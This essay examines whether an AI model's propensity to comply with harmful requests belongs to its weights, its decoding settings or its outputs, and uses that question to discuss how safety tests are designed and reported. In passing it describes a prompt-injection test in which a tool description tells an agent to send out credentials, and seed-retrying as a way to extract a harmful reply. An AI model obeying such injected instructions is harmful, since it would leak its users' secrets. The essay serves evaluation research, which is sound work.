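A harmful reply has no definite probability until someone chooses the decoding settings. The rival argument is that if the disposition to comply is that probability, it can't belong to the weights alone.

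Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, takes this view of probability in general. He argues that the probabilities in games of chance and physics experiments are dispositions of the whole experimental arrangement, which he calls propensities. He compares them to a field of forces, which physicists can't observe directly but use to explain the accelerations they do observe. A propensity similarly explains how often each result occurs. D. H. Mellor, in *The Matter of Chance* (1971), places propensities in the object instead.

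A loaded die might land on six 25 percent of the time and on each other number 15 percent. On Popper's view, the tendency to land on six belongs to the die, the throw, the table and gravity together. The loading works because gravity pulls the heavy side down, so the same die might not favour six if it were weightless on a space station.

On Mellor's view, the die has its propensity even while it sits in a box. An ordinary throw displays that propensity as a set of chances, 25 percent for six and 15 percent for each other number. A throw on the space station is a different kind of trial, so it may display different chances even though the die is the same.

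On Popper's view, the company's model forms part of two arrangements, one at temperature 1 with a 2 percent chance of compliance and one at temperature 2 with a 12 percent chance. On Mellor's view, there is one set of weights, and the two temperatures are two kinds of trial. Both views give the same probabilities, but they suit different comparisons. Mellor's description fits better when a model is compared before and after alignment training at the same settings, because the model itself explains the difference, just as the dice do when two of them behave differently on the same table. Popper's is more natural for a change of temperature, which is like moving one die from Earth into orbit, where any change in its behavior is explained by the surroundings.

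An intermediate position draws on McKitrick's argument that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object can gain or lose them without changing internally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists vulnerability and visibility among the examples. A village becomes less vulnerable to floods when someone builds a dam upstream, although nothing in the village has changed. If McKitrick is right, the weights could bear the disposition even though it depends on the settings. Raising the temperature could then change the weights' disposition to comply from 2 percent to 12 percent.

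The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key shows how opponents resist this. A key that opens his front door seems to lose that disposition when someone replaces the lock. Opponents answer that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. Similarly, a model's weights have the disposition to comply 12 percent of the time when sampled at temperature 2, whatever the current setting. This reply is consistent, but people who use the model still need to know how it will behave at its current setting.

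In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) objects that McKitrick's definition conflicts with the intuition that an object would have a disposition even in a world where nothing else existed. A lump of sugar would still be soluble in a universe without water. A file of weights could likewise have dispositions in a universe without computers. But the file alone would have no temperature, so there would be no single probability that it complies. The intuition therefore supports dispositions that specify the settings, such as the one for temperature 2, but not calling the weights safe without naming any settings.

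### Does a low temperature remove a disposition or mask it?

If the company switched its model to greedy decoding, the 2 percent of harmful replies would disappear. Philosophers describe two ways a disposition can fail to show itself. With a fink, the circumstance that should trigger the disposition removes it first, as when the sorcerer's spell makes a fragile glass tough the moment it is struck. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as when packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

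If the weights are the bearer, a low temperature is a mask, because every logit is the same as before. Retraining can produce the same replies by a different route. Suppose one company keeps the two-token model with its gap of 4 and runs it at temperature 0.5, while another retrains the model until the gap is 8 and runs it at temperature 1:

| Logit gap | Compliance at T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
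| 4 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 1.8% |

Suppose one company retrains a model and another serves the original at a low temperature, and users of both get a harmful reply 0.03 percent of the time. Nobody could tell the two services apart from their replies, however many they collected. If someone then runs both models at temperature 2, the original complies nearly seven times as often as the retrained one, because retraining weakened the disposition in the weights and the low temperature only masked it.

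If the bearer is the weights together with their settings, setting the temperature to 0.5 doesn't mask a disposition, because the model at that temperature is a different bearer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen similarly hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without the packing.

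Lewis suspects that the choice between these descriptions may be only "book-keeping". He adds that even someone who says that an antidote masks a poison will also want to say that the poison would kill if taken without the antidote. Similarly, a full description of the model has to include what it would do at temperature 2, whether or not anyone uses the word "mask". However, the encyclopedia notes a tension in Lewis's position. If the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck but its unpacked duplicate is, then exact duplicates can have different dispositions, which his principle forbids.

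A low temperature doesn't always protect users. For a request where "Sure" is 4 logits ahead, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises compliance from 98.2 to 99.97 percent. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and pacifist who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother. He says that the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. A filter that blocks harmful replies is like the brother, because it can protect users even if the weights favour compliance. A low temperature helps only when the weights already favour refusal, so the resulting safe replies can't be credited entirely to either the temperature or the weights.

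The same mechanism can be a fink on one view of what bears the disposition and a mask on another. A service might sample at temperature 1 but switch to greedy decoding when a classifier detects a dangerous request. If the weights bear the disposition to comply, the switch is a mask, because the weights don't change. If the bearer is the weights together with temperature 1, the switch is a fink, because the dangerous request causes the service to replace that configuration. If the bearer also includes the switching rule, the switch is neither, and the system has a low probability of complying.

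### Too many aligned objects

The configuration answer seems to create an enormous number of things to call aligned or misaligned. Software that accepts temperatures from 0 to 1 and top-p values from 0.01 to 1, both in steps of 0.01, allows 10,100 combinations. Popper's arrangement includes everything that affects the probability, so the number format and the load on the server would multiply the total beyond what anyone could test.

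Many of the differences between arrangements are too small to matter. With a logit gap of 4, compliance is 0.33 percent at temperature 0.70 and 0.36 percent at temperature 0.71. Batching also has little effect on a sampled reply, although under greedy decoding it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Someone who wants to know whether a model complies 2 or 12 percent of the time can treat many neighbouring arrangements as one.

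Another reply is that a single disposition can cover many circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most metaphysicians lean towards accepting such "multi-track" dispositions, though E. J. Lowe denies that they exist. The force on an electron varies with its distance from another charge, but physicists don't give the electron a new charge for every distance. A model could likewise have one disposition that gives a probability of compliance for each temperature. This removes the objection but brings the configuration answer very close to the weights answer, because only the weights stay the same across all the temperatures.

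Many bearers can plausibly share one set of weights. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simulated town, Smallville, whose residents all run on the same language model. Each resident also has its own written description and memory. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited everyone and asked what they would like to do. On the dispositional theories Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider, to desire something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They therefore ascribe the desire for a party to that resident, meaning the model together with that resident's memory. If the desire belonged to the shared weights alone, every resident would have it.

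The comparison better supports counting memory as part of what bears a goal than counting decoding settings as part of what bears a disposition, because the text in the resident's memory specifies a party, whereas a temperature doesn't specify anything the model will try to do.

### Only outputs harm anyone

Those who attribute the disposition to the outputs argue that if alignment matters because of harm, it should be judged by the replies people actually received. A model that nobody runs harms no one, and neither does a 2 percent chance of compliance that never produces a harmful reply. This standard is reasonable for deciding who is owed compensation or whether a service caused damage last year.

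It is a poor standard for safety because a run of good replies can be luck, as the company's hundred refusals in one week were.

Predicting a model's next reply also requires knowing the decoding settings, which a list of replies leaves out. Suppose a model has about a 12 percent chance of giving a harmful reply at temperature 2. Its log contains 990 replies from greedy decoding, all refusals, and ten replies at temperature 2, one of them harmful. The overall rate of harm in the log is 0.1 percent, which is far too low an estimate if the next request runs at temperature 2.

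Dice raise the same problem for the frequency theory of probability, which Popper opposes. On that theory, the probability of a six on one throw is the share of sixes in a long sequence to which the throw belongs. Suppose someone slips three throws of a fair die into thousands of throws of a loaded die that lands on six about a quarter of the time. The theory then gives each fair throw about a one-in-four chance of a six, when the chance is one in six. The frequency theorist can fix this by counting only throws made under the same conditions. Popper argues that this change looks slight but amounts to accepting propensities. Similarly, someone who sorts the log by model and temperature to make predictions has brought back the weights and settings that the outputs answer left out.

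Frequencies and propensities can't simply be equated, however. In *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Rosenthal objects to Popper's suggestion that a propensity shows itself as a characteristic frequency in the long run, because nothing guarantees that it will. A fair die could land on six a thousand times in a row, though this is very unlikely. A long log makes a large error improbable, but the observed rate is still not the disposition itself.

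A logit gap of 4 predicts a rate of compliance at every temperature, and an experiment could prove it wrong. It is therefore more informative than saying that a model complied because it was disposed to comply. A sceptic could say that explanations of the second kind show that dispositions explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similarly empty explanation from Molière, who joked about a philosopher explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

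### Is the greedy reply the model's real decision?

Some researchers treat the greedy reply as what the model has decided and sampling as noise added afterwards. The mathematics gives this view some support. Sampling at temperature $T$ is exactly equivalent to choosing the token

$$\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T g_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the token's logit and each $g_i$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. At $T=0$ the noise vanishes and the result is greedy decoding.

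The sampler supplies the noise, but how often the noise changes the result depends on the model. At temperature 1, sampling picks the lower-scoring of two tokens 1.8 percent of the time if their logits differ by 4, and nearly half the time if they are almost tied. Repeated sampling can therefore show how firm a refusal is, which a single greedy reply can't.

The greedy view also fails for the loaded die. Six is its most likely result, so a "greedy" die would land on six every time. The real die lands on other numbers three times out of four, and it would be a mistake to treat those throws as noise around a true result of six. Base models resemble the die in this respect because their training rewards accurate probabilities. A base model that continues "The coin landed on" should give heads and tails about equal probability. If heads is slightly more likely, greedy decoding writes "heads"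 every time, which misrepresents what the model learned.

Refusals are a harder case because developers don't want a model to help with a weapon even 2 percent of the time. One could therefore call the 2 percent an error and the refusal the intended decision. Howard and colleagues found that a model's internal activations predict its greedy refusal before it writes anything, which seems to fit this view. But some internal trace of the greedy reply is to be expected, since that reply depends only on the weights and the prompt, apart from rounding. And if the 2 percent is an error, training left it in the weights, and greedy decoding hides it without correcting it.

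Greedy decoding is an unreliable guide to the model's overall tendencies. It can miss the most likely complete response, and server load can change the result when the top tokens are nearly tied. It is best seen as one configuration among many, useful for showing which token is most probable at each step.

### Chance when the seed is fixed

All these arguments speak of the chance of a harmful reply. But fixing the seed, the batch and the rest of the serving stack fixes the reply too, so the company's 2 percent appears only when something is allowed to vary:

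| Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, prompt, temperature 1, seed and batch | Nothing | 0 or 1 |
| Weights, prompt and temperature 1 | Seed | 2% |
| Weights and prompt | Seed, and temperature (90% of requests greedy, 10% at temperature 1) | 0.2% |

The table assumes the same serving stack throughout. Each row is correct for a different question. Someone who attributes the disposition to the configuration would use the 2 percent. Someone who attributes it to the outputs would use the record of what happened once everything was fixed. Someone who attributes it to the weights would also let the settings vary, then use either an average, as in the last row, or the highest rate.

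Philosophers disagree about whether probabilities between 0 and 1 can be real chances in a deterministic world. Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007) that they cannot. Luke Glynn argues in *Deterministic Chance* (2010) that they can, because sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws even in a deterministic world, and the probabilities in those laws function as chances. If Schaffer is right, the 2 percent is not strictly a chance, although it could still describe the share of seeds that lead to compliance.

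The 2 percent may measure more than someone's ignorance. Popper points out that a person betting on a horse race looks for information about the horses, not about their own beliefs. In the same way, a tester can count the seeds that produce a harmful reply. If a program accepts 32-bit seeds, there are about 4.3 billion of them, and 2 percent is about 86 million. Manley and Wasserman's looser test of dispositions also relies on a proportion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to compare proportions of infinitely many situations. Seeds avoid this problem because there are finitely many and there is no obvious reason to count one more than another, but someone still has to decide how much each prompt and setting counts.

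The proportion also depends little on how the seeds are chosen. Henri Poincaré made a similar point about roulette, where a tiny difference in the push moves the ball from red to black, so almost any habit of pushing gives the two colours about equally often. Likewise, a good random number generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated draws, so almost any way of choosing seeds without looking at the replies will give a harmful reply about 2 percent of the time.

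A service that uses one seed for every request loses this protection. In the two-token model, each reply depends on a single draw, so if every harmful request has the same logit gap and gets the same draw, the model either refuses them all or complies with them all. The 2 percent rate also no longer applies when someone chooses seeds by their results. Someone who keeps trying new seeds will need about 50 attempts on average to find one that works, and on a fully deterministic server that seed will then produce the harmful reply every time.

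## What a safety test must specify, and who controls the settings

Any reported rate of harmful replies depends on what the tester held fixed and what varied, so a safety test has to state both. Some recent tests use temperature zero for every model, while others use each developer's recommended decoding settings or send no temperature, so the server's default applies.

### Temperature zero and developers' defaults

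Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, tested 18 models on 879 harmful prompts in Bengali and English. They set temperature to 0 and top-p to 1 for every model because Huang and colleagues had found that decoding settings alone could move the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95 percent. They write that temperature zero "isolates the model's policy decision from sampling noise".

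That finding is a good reason to use the same settings for every model, and to doubt that a result at one setting holds at others. In the Bengali study's main result, prompts in the style of a formal newspaper investigation got partly or fully harmful replies 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.8 percent for casual messages. Greedy decoding shows only which opening scores higher, so it can exaggerate or miss such an effect. Suppose formal wording reduces the logit advantage of refusing by 1. If the advantage falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the greedy reply switches from refusal to compliance, although the probability of compliance at temperature 1 rises only from 38 to 62 percent. If it falls from 4 to 3, the greedy reply is still a refusal, although the probability of compliance at temperature 1 rises from 1.8 to 4.7 percent. The gap between the two styles could therefore be larger or smaller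 than 17.5 points for users of a service that samples.

Islam and colleagues say that setting the temperature to zero does not replace an analysis of uncertainty. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling groups of related prompts. These intervals measure how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, but not how much the replies to one prompt would vary.

Some hosted models don't accept a temperature setting. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) set temperature to 0 where they could and otherwise relied on defaults they describe as deterministic or low in randomness. A default isn't always low, though. Anthropic's default temperature was 1 in 2025.

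Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with each developer's suggested settings, because most requests use them and they usually give better performance. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next ran at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS ran at temperature 1.1 with the same top-p. These tests are closer to what users get, but a ranking based on them reflects differences in settings as well as weights. Suppose two models each choose between "Sorry" and "Sure", with a logit gap of 2 in favour of "Sorry", and the software applies temperature before top-p. At temperature 0.6, "Sorry" has a probability of 96.6 percent, so top-p removes "Sure" and the model never complies. At 1.1, top-p keeps both tokens and the model complies 14 percent of the time.

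The same study reduced the randomness of its judge model by having it label each reply nine times and taking the majority vote. It seems to have drawn only one reply per prompt in each condition, since its total of 4.6 million calls matches about 22,000 prompts in five conditions for 32 models, ten of which ran in two modes. The vote can't show whether a second reply to the same prompt would have been different.

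### When the software sends no temperature

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) tested 11 models in five programming harnesses. Each of the 212 tasks contained a risk. In one, a tool's description included an instruction to send secret credentials with a routine query. A program checked whether the harm had occurred. Each task also had a harmless version to test whether the agent could do that kind of work.

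Four of the harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, named no temperature, so the server's default applied. The fifth, Mini-SWE-agent, sent a temperature for most models. The same model could therefore run at different temperatures in different harnesses. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of four runs caused harm, counting only tasks whose twin the agent always completed:

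| Model | Temperature in Mini-SWE-agent | Temperature in the other harnesses | Harm in Mini-SWE-agent | Harm in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 92.4% | 81.0–89.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 47.8% | 42.8–51.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | Server default | 28.4% | 42.7–77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | Server default | 65.2% | 50.8–57.1% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for the safety of stronger models than for weaker ones. They compared the three harnesses that ran every model, but one of these, Mini-SWE-agent, ran several strong models at a different temperature. Temperature probably wasn't the main cause of the differences. Qwen3.5-27B's harm rate varied by 11 points at a constant temperature, and Qwen3.8-27B's rate at 0.6 lay within the range of its rates at 1.0. At temperature 0, GLM-5.3 had its lowest harm rate and Claude Opus 4.6 had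 its highest, but the team had also turned off extended thinking for Claude's runs at that temperature.

Agents have another setting, reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. In an extra comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 27 percent of runs without reasoning and 23 percent with it. The temperature also changed, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The effort setting can also change before it reaches the model. Claude Code's requests specified high effort, but the program that passed them to the Qwen models changed this to "extra-high". The team could report such details because it recorded the final request each model received, which is a better source than the harness's settings page.

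Repeating each task four times also revealed harm that a single run would have missed. On average, one run caused harm in 46.0 percent of the eligible combinations of task, model and harness, and at least one of four runs did so in 55.0 percent. That second figure would have been about 91 percent ($1-0.54^4$) if every combination had the same 46 percent chance of harm in each run, but all four runs had the same outcome in about 82 percent of the combinations. Single runs therefore gave a fairly good estimate of the average rate of harm, but a poor picture of the 18 percent of combinations where the outcome varied.

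### How far rankings move

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, studied how much a tester could change a comparison between models by choosing among ordinary test settings. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on five benchmarks, with these options:

- four prompt templates, one of which asks the model to reason step by step
- greedy decoding, or sampling at temperature 0.3 or 0.7 with top-p at 0.9
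- zero, three or five worked examples in the prompt
- scoring by the text that the model writes, or by the probabilities that it assigns to a fixed list of answers

The second scoring method doesn't use sampling, so the researchers used it only with greedy decoding. This left 48 configurations on each of four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth, which allows only scoring by probability. Across all models and benchmarks, there were 612 results.

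For each pair of models A and B, they counted the configurations in which A scored higher ($N_+$) and those in which B did ($N_-$). The flip rate is the share that goes against the majority:

$$\rho_{\text{flip}}=\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of configurations. A rate of 0 means that the order never reverses, and 0.5 means that the configurations split evenly. Three models can appear in six possible orders:

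| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Orders reached | Highest flip rate without temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 | 47.2% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 | 50.0% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 | 36.1% |
| XSTest | Unnecessary refusals | 29.2% | 6 | 30.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 | 25.0% |

On XSTest, a tester could therefore produce any ranking of the three models. One of the six orders appeared only at temperature 0.7. Without that temperature and the step-by-step template, five orders remained. But temperature had little effect on the flip rates (last column). Templates and scoring methods probably matter more, at least at temperatures up to 0.7. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed when the researchers scored only by probability, but the flip rate was 36.1 percent when they scored only written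 text.

The flip rate counts every reversal equally, however small. Each benchmark had about 295 questions, so a single question could decide which of two similar models ranked higher. Two nearly equal models could have a flip rate close to 50 percent without any large difference in behaviour.

Li and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "model A is safer than B" describes the models together with the test setup. This is right for a comparison made in one configuration. Their method can also support a broader claim, a comparative version of the weights answer, because a flip rate of zero means that one model never scored worse than the other anywhere in the stated range.

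Even a full list of decoding settings can leave it unclear how a test was run. In a separate check, the researchers ran one Qwen model through three popular testing packages, with greedy decoding, no worked examples, the same precision and the same seed. The scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One package compared the probabilities of full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own set of 300 questions. A report that lists only "TruthfulQA, greedy, seed 42" could refer to any of the three results.

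Precision usually mattered less. The main grid used 4-bit weights, and the researchers repeated 54 tests in BF16. The median change was 1.7 points, and the order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. But one model's score on XSTest changed by 20.7 points, so a tester can't assume that precision is unimportant.

### Does one greedy reply hide harm?

Joshi and colleagues object to tests based on a single greedy reply. If each sampled reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, 16 independent draws will include at least one harmful reply about 15 percent of the time. A greedy test would still record zero risk if the greedy reply happened to be safe.

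They illustrate the argument by comparing the share of attack prompts with a harmful greedy reply to the share with at least one harmful reply among eight samples. The table shows four of their seven models. The "hidden share" is the part of the eight-sample risk that the greedy test missed:

| Model | Greedy | Any of eight samples | Difference (points) | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 20% |
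| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 | 89% |

The caption attributes these results to "our simulations", so they are better read as an illustration than as measurements of the named models.

The comparison also changes both the decoding method and the number of tries. Eight tries can raise the chance of harm at most eightfold, so Llama's 32 percent chance in eight tries could reflect an average rate per reply as low as 4 percent, which is below the greedy rate of 6 percent. The table therefore can't show that a sampled reply is more likely to be harmful than a greedy one.

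Joshi and colleagues add that greedy testing misses a larger share of the risk in stronger models. For the last three models in the table, though, the difference between the two tests is almost constant, at 25 or 26 points, and that share rises mainly because the greedy rate falls. A model that becomes safer under greedy decoding will look worse on this measure if sampling still adds the same amount of risk.

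The basic objection to greedy testing is still correct. When Howard and colleagues tried prompts ten times at temperature 1, 3 to 17 percent of those refused under greedy decoding failed at least once. A greedy test can't detect these cases, however many prompts it includes.

### Three kinds of stability

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals, which makes the dispute about deterministic inference easier to settle. Bitwise determinism means the same request always gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means individual replies may differ, but the proportions of outcomes stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Semantic stability means the wording may change, but the meaning or decision does not.

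A system can have one of these properties without the others. A model that complies with a request exactly half the time on every server is distributionally reproducible, but its decision is very unstable. In the agent tests by Feng and colleagues, each model's overall rate of harm varied little between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.2 points), even though the outcomes of many individual tasks changed. A server with batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding is bitwise deterministic, but a small change in the wording of a request might still turn a refusal into compliance.

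Exact repetition makes it easier to find out why a reply changed. An engineer who changes a system prompt and gets a different reply needs to know that the prompt caused the difference, not the server load. After a software update, identical replies to a thousand stored requests are good evidence that nothing important changed. An outside auditor who reruns a developer's test and gets different text has a reason to ask whether the weights or the software are the same.

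Being able to reproduce a reply exactly also helps after an incident. Suppose a user reports a harmful reply from a model that complies with that request 2 percent of the time. Investigators who sample new replies will need about 50 attempts on average to get a harmful one, and may never get the one the user reported. If the service recorded the seed and settings and runs deterministically, they can reproduce the reported reply in one attempt. They can then change one part of the request at a time to see what caused the harm.

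Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits, but they object to making it the normal way of running and judging models. They usually treat deterministic inference as greedy decoding, and their requirements for bitwise determinism rule out sampling. Those requirements are too strict, because SGLang's deterministic mode gives the same reply for the same seed at temperatures above zero. A tester can therefore draw 1,000 replies at temperature 1, each with a different recorded seed, estimate the rate of harm, and reproduce any reply exactly.

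The two goals don't conflict in testing. They are harder to reconcile when running a service, because an investigator can replay a user's reply only if the service ran deterministically. The service can still give varied replies by choosing a new random seed for each request and recording it. Running deterministically slows the service somewhat, though recent systems have reduced the slowdown. A service that won't accept the slowdown can store the replies instead, which proves what users received but makes it harder to find out why they received it.

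The tested stack differs from the deployed one if only the tester uses batch-invariant kernels. Kadadekar advises testing the exact stack that will serve users, which matters most under greedy decoding. If the service uses sampling, the tester can run a smaller test on the ordinary kernels to check whether the two stacks give similar rates.

### Who can change the settings

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose any temperature. The developer can only recommend values, usually in a configuration file that comes with the weights. Programs such as vLLM read this file automatically and use their own defaults if it gives no values. This happened in the tests by Feng and colleagues, where Qwen3.5-4B ran at temperature 1 with no truncation in the four harnesses that set no temperature.

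Recommended settings can change from one model version to the next. The default temperature was 0.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing the two at their defaults also compares two temperatures. When both ran in Mini-SWE-agent at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the newer model caused harm in 47.8 percent of tasks and the older one in 92.4 percent, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the weights.

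The provider of a hosted model decides how much control users have over its settings. Anthropic has become stricter about temperature. Feng and colleagues could run Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 accept only the default temperature. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Feng and colleagues set a reasoning effort and left the temperature unspecified.

OpenAI, like Google Cloud, makes only a limited promise about repeatability. According to Joshi and colleagues, it warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. It offers a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps developers notice when its systems have changed.

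If a provider locks a hosted model's temperature at 1, outside testers can't follow the convention of testing at temperature zero, so they need several replies per prompt. But a safety claim then has to cover a much narrower range of settings, because a test at temperature 1 applies to every user until the provider changes it. For such a service, it makes little practical difference whether alignment is a property of the weights alone or of the weights with their settings.

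Who controls the settings matters a lot for open-weight models, because users can change the temperature themselves. A developer who tests only at the recommended temperature hasn't measured how the model behaves for someone who doubles it. The developer can't prevent users from doing this but can measure the effect before release.

Even when the temperature is locked, users can ask again, change the wording or, where the provider allows it, change the reasoning effort. The people who build a harness make further choices that the user may never see. Codex, for example, set reasoning effort to medium for GPT-5.5 but low for GPT-5.6 Sol.

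### A specimen claim

Suppose the company in the earlier example now tests its model on 200 harmful requests and plans to release the weights. A properly stated result would need at least the following details. All the entries are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Version 3.1, identified by the checksum of the file |
| Precision | BF16, not quantized |
| Serving stack | A named version of vLLM in batch-invariant mode, on one H100 GPU |
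| Decoding settings | Greedy, temperature 1 and temperature 2, with no truncation or penalties |
| Prompts | 200 published requests, with the company's system prompt and one fixed template |
| Samples per prompt | One with greedy decoding, 50 at each higher temperature, with all seeds recorded |
| Scoring | A named judge model, with a person checking every reply that it labels harmful |
| Harmful replies, greedy | 0 of 200 |
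| Harmful replies, temperature 1 | 200 of 10,000 (2.0%), from 31 of the requests |
| Harmful replies, temperature 2 | 1,200 of 10,000 (12.0%), from 140 of the requests |
| Worst request at temperature 1 | 18 harmful replies of 50 (36%) |

The company could then write: "On these 200 requests, version 3.1 in BF16, with the listed stack and prompts, gave harmful replies 2.0 percent of the time at temperature 1 (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.8) and 12.0 percent at temperature 2. It gave none with greedy decoding."

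The confidence interval must account for the similarity between replies to the same request. If the company treated all 10,000 replies as independent, its interval would be too narrow, at 1.7 to 2.3 percent. It should instead resample whole requests, much as Islam and colleagues did with groups of related prompts. In an extreme case, all 200 harmful replies could come from four requests that produce a harmful reply every time. The test would then contain only four independent failures among 200 requests, and the interval would be about 0.5 to 5 percent.

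A safety test should report the result for the worst request separately, because an average can hide it. If a typical request has a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful reply, someone who makes it ten times has about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one. For the worst request, the chance over ten tries is about 99 percent.

Fifty samples per request are enough for a fairly good estimate of the average rate of harmful replies across requests, but not to show that an individual request is safe. If none of the 50 replies to a request is harmful, the true rate for that request could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 replies with no harmful ones. Larsen's advice to draw several samples per prompt is therefore a minimum for spotting unstable decisions, and detecting rare failures takes many more.

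The details also show when the claim stops applying. If someone compresses the weights to 4 bits, the company has to test the result as a new model. If the company later locks its own service at temperature 1, with the same system prompt and no additional filter, the 2.0 percent figure applies to the service, which would fail because the company's tolerance was 1 percent. Someone who downloads version 3.1 and runs it at temperature 1.5 can expect a rate between the two measured ones, but the company hasn't tested that setting and can't state a rate for it.
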